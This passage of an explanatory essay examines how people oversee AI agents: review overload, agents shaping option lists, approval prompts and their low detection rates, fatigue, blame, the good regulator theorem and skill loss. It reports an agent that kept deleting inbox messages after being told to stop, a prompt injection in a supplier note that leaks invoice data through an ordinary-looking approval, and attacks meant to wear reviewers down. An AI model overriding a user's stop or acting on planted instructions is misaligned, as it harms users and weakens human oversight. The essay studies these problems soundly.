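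She could instead give every proposal 8 minutes. If mistakes are evenly spread, this is better than fully reviewing only 12, as long as a short look catches more than a fifth of what a full review would. Whether it does depends on the kind of mistake. Eight minutes is plenty to spot a 90% discount, but probably not to discover that a correct-looking average came from a bad procedure.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied how reviewers at a mid-sized software firm worked under this kind of pressure. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.) The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers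 between January 2024 and April 2026.

The study estimated the effect of AI by comparing each developer's monthly output before and after they started using it, then subtracting the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept rising with use. The main estimate of the total gain is 46%. Actual output per active developer rose more, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, but that increase includes the effect of changes across the whole company. The size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

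The figures on review don't depend on that estimate. The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median size of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
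| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. On these percentages, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers as a group were doing more, but the median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month. The number that the median reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but it seems unlikely that reviewers spent twice as much time reading carefully and had no more comments to make.

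It is less clear whether this harmed the company. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did fixes made after merging. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers were good enough to replace it. He and colleagues warn, though, that the share of changes accepted is a poor measure of quality once review has become more lenient. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so the researchers treat the gains in output as an upper bound for other companies.

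Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found a similar shortage of human attention at the AI developer. They used employment records, usage logs, calendars, staff surveys, 17 interviews and other data. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote.

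In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that agents in Claude sessions spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. In a ten-hour session, the agent would work for two hours, so doubling its speed would save only one hour. If it never had to wait for people, it could do up to five times as much work in the same ten hours, which would give people up to five times as much to review.

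In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) interprets the Anthropic study using an older idea from safety research, that automation changes the kind of work people do instead of simply reducing it. He points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This is relevant to oversight because an idle agent adds no disturbances. If a company doesn't need the extra output, letting its agents wait is about the easiest form of attenuation.

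Anthropic's employees have mostly responded by trying to expand what they can oversee. They do more of what the study calls meta-work, which includes monitoring chains of agents and building tools that show what agents are doing. The share of their interactive Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Their share of working hours spent on this may be different. Employees are using agents to help manage other agents, and the agents they use for this can make mistakes too.

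### Who decides which projects exist

A reviewer with 60 proposals knows which ones she hasn't reviewed, but she has no record of the proposals an agent never made.

Suppose there are thirty projects the shop could take on this spring. The agent sends the manager a list of five and she picks one. Her choice is one of five, or about 2.3 bits. The agent's list is one of 142,506 possible lists of five, or about 17 bits. As with the twenty products, the agent's influence is smaller than that, since many of those lists would have led her to the same project or to one just as good. How much she loses depends on how the agent draws up the list. If it picks five projects at random, the best of them will rank about fifth in her preferences on average. If it happens to list the five she would like least, the best she can do is her twenty-sixth choice, however carefully she compares them. In terms of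 Ashby's law, leaving a project off the list removes one of the responses available to her.

This can happen even if an agent has no aims of its own. An agent that works from sales records will tend to propose projects that those records suggest, such as new discounts or different order sizes. It may never propose that the Saturday assistant spend a morning with a plumber learning about boilers, because nothing in those records would suggest it.

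Organizations had this problem, which political scientists call agenda-setting, long before they had AI. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people can exercise power by keeping an issue from coming up for decision, as well as by winning the argument when it does. A company's board often chooses among investments proposed by its managers, who have already ruled out most of the alternatives. If they propose a new warehouse and nobody suggests repairing the old one, the board can only approve or reject the new one.

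Boards have some protection against a project being left out, because their information comes from people who disagree. Department heads compete for the same money, and a project that one of them omits may turn up in another's budget. A director may also remember it from last year or hear about it from a customer. Ten agents built on the same model and reading the same records may all omit the same project, and comparing their lists would then not reveal it. Human managers also submit only a few proposals, because each takes effort to prepare. Agents can prepare many more, and a manager who spends her day judging them has no time to consider what they left out.

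A planning agent can also widen a manager's choice. A busy manager might have thought of only three projects herself, so if the agent suggests five others, she has eight to choose from. The agent narrows her choice only if its list replaces a search that she or somebody else would have made. She can ask which ideas it rejected, but this reveals only the ideas it considered. Limits on the goals an agent may set for itself can prevent it from starting an unwanted project, but they won't add a missing one to the list.

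Agents already decide which options people choose from, at least on a small scale. In a sample of 500,000 completed stretches of work, Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between proposed approaches. These were mostly choices about how to do a job the user had already assigned. The study didn't measure how often a better approach was missing from the options.

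Cheap AI labour can also change which projects get done, even when people still choose them. In earlier research on its own staff, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude's help would not otherwise have been done. Each of those jobs may have been worth doing, but together they add to the work that somebody must oversee.

Nearly all of these measurements concern tasks that people assigned. Users set Claude Code to work, and OpenAI's completion rates cover tasks that researchers delegated. The developers in the study by He and colleagues used AI to meet a target that their management had set. The six-to-one ratio at Anthropic leaves out agents that run fully autonomously, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. The figures are fairly good evidence about the volume of work and the length of runs, but provide very little evidence about projects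 that agents start themselves.

The available evidence suggests that people still make most of the larger choices. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that people set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. But share of text is a poor measure of influence, because a list of five projects is shorter than the code for any one of them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes counting how much research and development AI performs. The Rundown AI reports that, by that count, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's own work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a person still chose the task.

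AI agents may be starting to contribute ideas. In interviews with OpenAI, researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's 2026 models. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about the early stage of training.

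## Approving each action

When a person has to approve each action, the agent can't act without her consent. How safe this is depends on what she can see when she answers and how often she has to answer.

### What happens at a prompt

Suppose the shop's agent needs the manager's approval before it contacts a supplier. It decides to cancel the reorder of boiler valves and writes the email. Software outside the language model holds the email and shows the manager a short description, perhaps only the recipient and the subject. If she approves, the email goes out. If she refuses, the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way or moves on.

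Telling an agent to ask first doesn't guarantee that it will. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) accordingly classes an instruction in a project file as a preference and a permission rule as a control.

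A refusal blocks one action but doesn't change the agent's approach. If the manager refuses to let the agent cancel the valves, it might propose ordering one a year instead. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools let users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

Most of the 15 commercial systems covered in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask the user to approve individual commands or calls. Devin, a coding agent, instead asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also let the user change an action's details before it runs, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

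### How much a yes or no can carry

A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, and only when both answers are equally likely. If the overseer approves a share *p* of the prompts, the entropy of her answers is:

H(R) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (online by April 2026) reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts. At that rate, a user's answer to a prompt carries at most 0.37 bits of information on average. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a rate of 97%, which lowers the maximum to 0.19 bits. Anthropic gave no sample size for either rate, so the rise may reflect a different set of users.

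At a 97% approval rate, 100 answers carry at most 19 bits, enough to dictate the agent's treatment of about eight slow-selling products at 2.32 bits each. The amount that regulates the agent may be far lower because, under the law of requisite variety, an answer regulates only to the extent that it depends on what the agent proposed.

Anthropic also reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so an answer about a plan can carry up to 0.96 bits of information. But a plan covers many actions, so the maximum per action may be no higher than when users approve each action separately. A typed correction can carry much more information than approving or rejecting a plan or an action.

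A high approval rate doesn't prove that approval is failing. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 30 are bad, and three reviewers each approve 970 of them.

| How the reviewer refuses 30 actions | Bad actions refused | Good actions refused | Information about which actions are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses exactly the bad ones | 30 | 0 | 0.19 bits per prompt |
| Notices a few bad ones and misjudges some good ones | 4 | 26 | 0.005 bits per prompt |
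| Picks at random | about 1 | about 29 | 0 |

The reviewer who refuses exactly the bad actions is a perfect gate. She needs only 0.19 bits, because that is the entropy of the distinction between good and bad actions when 97% are good. All three reviewers have the same approval rate, so an organization needs their detection rates (the share of bad actions each one refuses) to tell them apart. It can't calculate these from a log of approvals, because nobody has marked which approved actions were bad.

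### How many bad actions people catch

To measure detection, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose by approving, which may have made them careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had a commercial reason to make manual approval look bad.

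People did much better in Yan's study, which involved participants from outside the software industry. The 34 who had to approve every action supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. They blocked about 60% of those seven and approved 94% of the actions that the tasks required. Only 21% allowed the assistant to post publicly that the user was travelling, whereas 88% allowed it to call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would probably not mind.

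The difference between 13.6% and 60% may be partly due to how often bad actions came up. When seven of 18 requests are out of bounds, people soon learn to look for them. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to what an overseer of a fairly reliable agent would face.

Detection also depends on what the approval prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary. The prompt would have been the same if the file had contained only the totals, so the user's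 answer can't reflect the difference.

They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 people using each kind. Everyone judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
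| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Spelling out the consequence seemed to help further, but the estimated difference from the plain log was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Making 100 decisions would take 55 minutes with the best prompt, compared with 27 with the shortest. People using the best prompt still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

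### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention to what one approves after answering many prompts. In Anthropic's test, people caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop could reflect differences between testers, since those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

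In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

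People may also be less careful than they think. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily noticed defects that caused visible failures. They often missed defects that produced no warning, yet remained highly confident in their checking.

Attention can also decline because reviewers come to trust the agent, not only because they get tired. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, a regular user of AI said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This is a fairly sensible way to use limited attention, since an agent that has been right 200 times will probably be right again. But when the agent does propose a bad action, the reviewer has good reason not to expect it. A break might cure the reviewer's tiredness, but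 it wouldn't remove this confidence.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that constant approval also erodes the skills that overseers need, and that it could corrupt the training of later agents. Developers often treat approval as a sign that an agent has done well, so if tired overseers approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour agents that write confident, simplified plans. They propose this as a possible mechanism but don't measure its strength. Attackers could also exploit fatigue, and the *Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

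Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other remedies, that the organization plant known errors among the agent's proposals and count how many the overseer catches, which would also supply the missing detection rate. If she misses too many, she gets a break, a different task or more training. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results against employees. Without such a test, an organization may not notice the decline, since its records will still show a person approving every action.

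### Automatic approval and interruption

Many people respond to approval prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Nearly all of these rules were very broad. Many let the agent run any Python program, which means an agent that can write its own programs can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off altogether.

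*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 incident reports, 105 of which involved a weakness in the user's review. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files. These counts don't measure how risky automatic approval is, because the reports leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

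Experienced users are more likely to let the agent work without approving each action. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, covered people who had signed up for Claude Code since the previous September. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

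Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it would mean that experienced users still oversee the agent. But users who approve every action can correct the agent at the next prompt, while those who have turned the prompts off have to interrupt it, so some of the increase in interruptions would happen even if users were no more watchful. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting than average from the start.

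Other Anthropic data suggest that human involvement falls as tasks become more complex. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, and approving every step soon becomes impractical.

### Where approval works well

Approval works best for actions that are rare, consequential and hard to undo. The study that found 0.8% of agents' actions to be irreversible gives a rough idea of how much time a reviewer could save by checking only such actions. A person who spent 16 seconds on each of 1,000 actions would need about four and a half hours. If she saw only the eight irreversible ones, she could spend five minutes on each and finish in 40 minutes.

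People seem willing to pay attention to such requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. Anthropic argued for automated checks but still advised users to review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service.

The other actions then go ahead without her, so somebody has to sort the actions correctly. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which fixed rules block dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones, and leave the rest for a person to decide. It sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The cancelled boiler valves would probably pass as low-risk because the shop can reorder a valve at any time, even though a plumber who has gone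 elsewhere is harder to win back.

Requiring approval for every action can also make sense during the first weeks of a deployment. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, argues that reading every output early on is how an organization learns what its system does. The manager's answer can convey at most 1 bit to the agent, but she can learn far more than that from the prompt. After a week of reading proposed cancellations, she might notice that the agent ignores who buys a product. She could then change its instructions or permissions, which would do more good than refusing one cancellation at a time. Once she stops learning from the prompts, she no longer has this reason to read them all.

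### Responsibility without control

An approval prompt also creates a record that a particular person agreed to an action. If the action does harm, others may treat that record as proof that she was in control.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how people take the blame for automated systems they had limited control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

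One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators inferred from another reading that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Elish accepts that their decision made the accident worse. But managers had ignored earlier trouble with clogged filters, and the designers had left the operators to guess at the water level. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error.

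In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin sees the driver's distraction as a predictable result of asking someone to watch a system that rarely fails. More broadly, Htin criticizes laws such as the EU's AI Act for requiring a human overseer to be present without ensuring that the overseer can do the job.

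Some companies may even find this convenient. The software engineer Kyle Kingsbury, quoted by Willison (2026), predicts that some people will in effect work as "meat shields", accountable for the AI systems they supervise.

Blame can also disappear. The economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which no one can be held to account for a decision. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a note on his book *The Unaccountability Machine*, gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff. A guest arrives and the room isn't ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but can't hire cleaners, and the complaint never reaches the executive. According to Davies, a sink has to prevent the people affected by a decision from influencing the system.

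An approval prompt could produce either result. The shop's owner might blame the manager for approving the email about the valves, although it was one of 60 that day and the prompt showed only a subject line. Or the manager might say the agent recommended it and the software company might say she approved it, leaving the plumber with nobody to complain to.

Davies holds that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. Taken literally, this makes the manager fully accountable, because she could have refused. A Working Library adds that the person must also understand what she is trying to accomplish when she uses that power. The manager could refuse but had no way of knowing that she should, so her effective variety was much smaller than the two buttons suggest.

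Organizations still have good reason to name an approver. The plumber needs somebody to complain to who has the authority to stop the agent or change its permissions. Without such a person, the shop might go on losing customers while its records showed lower stock and no errors. Legal responsibility also gives companies a reason to pay for safeguards. For this reason, Htin regards human oversight as a starting point, but would make companies that use AI responsible for designing the overseer's job around what people can do and for training overseers to handle failures.

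Mitchell and colleagues add that the approver should not benefit from the approval. A large company can arrange this, but a shop with one manager can't. The shop can still make the manager responsible only for decisions she has the time and information to make. For example, she would be responsible for letting the agent write to suppliers at all, which she could consider for a week, but not for approving its sixtieth email on a Friday.

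## What an overseer must understand

A shop manager who has a week to decide whether an agent may write to suppliers can still decide badly if she doesn't understand what the agent does or what the shop needs. How much she has to understand is partly a mathematical question, which Ashby took up near the end of his career with Roger Conant, an information engineer at the University of Illinois.

### The good regulator theorem

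In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that a successful regulator needs a model of the system it regulates. Engineers were by then modelling the air traffic around New York and the flow of money between banks, but they regarded models as optional.

Their setting resembles Ashby's game of letters, with the states of the system as the rows, but each state has a fixed probability. The regulator's behaviour is a set of probabilities, one for each response in each state, so it may respond differently to the same state at different times. The best regulators are those that minimise the entropy of the outcomes.

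According to the theorem, the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response *r* to the same state *s*, so its behaviour is a mapping, *r* = *h*(*s*). Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because its responses are the states of the system "as seen through a mapping".

The proof supposes the opposite, that one of the best regulators sometimes meets a particular state with a response that leads to outcome *a* and sometimes with one that leads to *b*. Over all states, *a* occurs 60% of the time and *b* 40%, an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the regulator used the first response more often, *a* might occur 70% of the time and *b* 30%. The entropy would then fall to 0.88 bits, so the regulator wasn't one of the best. In a best regulator, therefore, all the responses to one state must lead to the same outcome. The regulator can keep any one of them and drop the rest without changing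 its results, which leaves a single response for each state.

A mapping can drop a lot of detail. Suppose the shop manager has to decide which of four products to reorder.

| Product | If she reorders | If she cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler valves that regular plumbers buy | good | bad |
| Snow shovels in November | good | bad |
| Snow shovels in March | bad | good |
| Paint in a colour nobody wants | bad | good |

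The best rule for the shop is to reorder the first two and cancel the others. If the four cases are equally likely, they have an entropy of 2 bits, but her responses have only 1. Someone who knew only that she had reordered a product couldn't tell whether it was valves or shovels. Her model of the stock is coarse, like a subway map, which Conant and Ashby mention as a model that is accurate only in its connections. She needs to know very little about valves, but she must group them with the November shovels. The shop's agent, working from sales figures, grouped the valves with the paint.

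Conant and Ashby also distinguish regulators that respond to errors from regulators that respond to causes. A cow's brain contains a centre that generates more heat when the blood gets cold. Normally, though, when ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold and its blood warms up without cooling first. A regulator that waits for errors can never keep the outcome perfectly steady, whereas one that detects causes sometimes can. A manager who waits until the plumbers stop coming is responding to an error. To respond to the cause, she has to know that the agent ignores who buys a product.

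### What the theorem leaves open

The paper's title is a stronger claim than its theorem, and the mathematician John Baez, among others, has doubted that the proof supports the title. One difficulty is that Conant and Ashby measure success by how steady the outcomes are. A manager who cancelled the valves and November shovels and reordered the other two would therefore count as a perfect regulator, because every result would be bad.

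The word "model" also covers more than most readers would expect. Suppose the suppliers gave a full refund for any unsold stock. Reordering every product would then always work, and it would be the simplest of the best rules. That rule is a mapping, so it counts as a model of the stock, even though it contains no information about the stock.

Some of the best regulators aren't models even in this broad sense. If two suppliers sold equally good valves and the manager tossed a coin to choose between them, her response to a shortage would vary but the result wouldn't. Conant and Ashby accept that such regulators exist and call them unnecessarily complex.

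The theorem also doesn't require a person to hold an explicit picture of the system. Conant and Ashby write that a model may simply develop as a regulator improves. An experienced manager may reorder the right stock without being able to explain her rule, and her habits would satisfy the theorem as well as a written procedure would. But when an organization replaces her, it can pass on a procedure more easily than a habit.

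The proof's assumptions are a bigger problem for anyone overseeing an AI agent. The proof lets the regulator's response depend on the system's actual state, as if a manager always knew which state the system was in. In practice, working that out is most of her job. The proof also assumes that the probabilities of the states stay roughly constant, though Conant and Ashby allow them to change slowly if the regulator's model changes too. But an agent's behaviour can change overnight when its developer releases a new version, and the manager's sense of its usual mistakes may then be out of date.

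In *Requisite Complexity*, the physicist James Crutchfield reinterprets the theorem using later work on information and nonlinear systems. He argues that a main lesson of twentieth-century mathematics and physics is that prediction, mechanistic understanding and design are difficult, and gives chaos as an example. A regulator may therefore need a model that nobody can build.

*General agents need world models* (Richens et al., 2025) comes closer to proving the popular version of the theorem. It shows that an artificial agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, assuming it can observe that environment fully. Although the proof isn't about human overseers, it suggests why a rule of thumb might be enough to supervise one routine task but not to judge whatever projects an agent proposes.

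Under the theorem, as under the law of requisite variety, an overseer can ignore differences that don't call for different responses. But the theorem can't show which differences matter in a particular workplace.

### What the biologists had to know

Passi and Singh studied this question in the computational biology laboratory where an agent had used one fruit fly to represent a whole group. Biologists and computer scientists there turned ordinary research jobs, such as computing a statistic or drawing a plot, into repeatable tasks. They ran agents including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on these tasks and compared results across versions and prompts. Passi and Singh took fieldnotes on the team's meetings and conversations, and interviewed people who build and use agents elsewhere.

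They propose four conditions for effective oversight:

- **Knowledge:** the overseer understands what the system can do, how it works and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** she can see and interpret its intermediate steps as well as its output.
- **Control:** she can direct how it works, for example by limiting its tools or forbidding some courses of action.
- **Intervention:** she can pause, redirect or undo its work before errors compound.

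Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Yet in the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders put most effort into intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

In the theorem's terms, knowledge supplies the mapping, observation reveals the state, and control determines which responses are available. The fruit fly case shows why an overseer needs both knowledge and observation. The agent had picked a fly with a lot of labelled data and in effect copied its record to stand in for the others. The project's lead researcher, identified by the pseudonym Ryo, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". To catch the substitution, the team had to see the agent's steps and know that the laboratory averages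 each fly first because the variation between flies is part of what makes the measurement meaningful. A visitor without that knowledge might have read the same log and missed the problem.

In another task, an agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance", when the leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is in the air. Software tracked points on the fly's body in each frame of a video. The agent had to convert the position of a leg tip into a speed, smooth out the noise and count the leg as on the ground when the speed was below 20. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent also had to match them against a second file that recorded when it was. In this task, moving data between two programming languages can leave every label off by one frame without any error message.

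Ryo described this as a fault that sometimes occurs, and Passi and Singh don't say how often. The overseer of even this small task needs to know about both programming and flies. Someone who didn't understand programming would have no reason to suspect the fault, and a programmer who knew nothing about flies might forget to exclude the moments when the fly was grooming itself.

Ryo could reduce what he had to understand by using a single cutoff to label the leg movements. A trained classifier could have used more information, but he could see the cutoff as a dotted line on the graph and check the agent's labels against it. An organization might likewise prefer a slightly less accurate method if its staff can tell when the method goes wrong.

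The team disagreed about how much of their knowledge to give the agent at the start. A minimal prompt contained the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the prompt writer would deserve the credit for the agent's success. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. A manager who only wants the job done may not mind putting the solution in the prompt, but she can do so only if she already knows how to do the job.

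Passi and Singh base their four conditions on this fieldwork and earlier research, but they haven't tested whether overseers who meet all four catch more mistakes. The cases better support the narrower claim that expert knowledge can be necessary. Overseers who start with that knowledge may lose it over time.

### How overseers lose their skills

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examines the role of people who monitored automated industrial processes. Designers often regarded human operators as unreliable and tried to remove them, but left them the tasks nobody knew how to automate, including taking over when the automation failed. As a system became more advanced, its safety could depend more on the operator, who got less practice.

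Bainbridge gave two reasons why knowledge fades in this kind of job. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. They also develop it only by using it and finding out whether it worked, so classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. She added that an operator in the middle of a task remembers not only raw readings but also the predictions and decisions he has already made, which will help him with whatever happens next. Someone who takes over suddenly has no such predictions or decisions to draw on.

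She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. The same could happen at the hardware shop. The present manager ordered stock herself for years, so she recognizes the boiler valve when she sees it on a list. If the Saturday assistant succeeds her and has only ever approved the agent's orders, he may see just a product that sells four times a year. He would have the same authority and the same list of cancelled orders as she did, but his effective variety would be smaller.

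*The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes up Bainbridge's work and criticizes specialists who treat variation in human performance as something to eliminate or control. It argues that few of their own solutions would work without that variation. This fits the law of requisite variety fairly well. A checklist that makes every overseer respond identically may prevent some careless mistakes, but it also removes responses that an unusual case might need.

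Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They describe a cycle in which people who delegate work get less practice at seeking evidence and questioning results, become worse at judging the agent, and so rely on it more. Beginners may never acquire these skills. This happens more slowly than approval fatigue, and rest won't reverse it.

Their evidence that skills decline comes mostly from other uses of AI. One study they cite, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths. In colonoscopies done without the system, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

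Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which people who used a language model to write essays showed less connectivity between brain regions as they wrote. This is weaker evidence of lost skill, since lower connectivity might partly reflect an easier task and doesn't show whether someone can still judge an essay.

The cited evidence on agents mainly covers how people check work now. Experienced developers who oversee coding agents often assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. They can also become so unfamiliar with the code that they struggle to find simple faults. These habits could result from lost skill, but they could equally be shortcuts that busy people would take on their first day. To find out which, researchers would have to test the same overseers before and after months of working with agents. For now, it is reasonable to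 infer from related work that overseeing agents weakens people's ability to oversee them, but the effect has not been measured.

Some people may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user must follow as they happen. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. These obstacles would make learning harder, but not necessarily impossible. Passi and Singh describe one way people might learn. When an agent finishes only 80% of a task, the user has to work out why it stopped, and repeated experiences can teach her where failures are likely. A more reliable agent would give her fewer chances to learn this way.

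An organization can deliberately give its overseers practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the task without AI, and that they record their own judgment before seeing the agent's. In the shop, the manager might place every tenth week's orders herself, or write down which five products she would cut before opening the agent's list. The second exercise takes a few minutes and would also show where she and the agent disagree. Both exercises take up some of the time the agent saved, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance on AI.

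### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these conditions into legal requirements. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, lists five things the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column below applies them to an agent that ranks job applicants.

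| What the overseer must be able to do | What this might involve |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that it reads only application forms, and noticing if it stops shortlisting older applicants |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | Remembering that the first name on a list isn't necessarily the best |
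| Interpret its output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 80 is a probability or a rank |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interviewing the applicant it put ninth |
| Intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop | Halting it before it sends the rejection letters |

The first three abilities mostly concern understanding and the last two concern responses, so the list largely overlaps with Passi and Singh's four conditions. One difference is that Article 14 addresses what the system must make possible. Article 26 requires the organization using a high-risk system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

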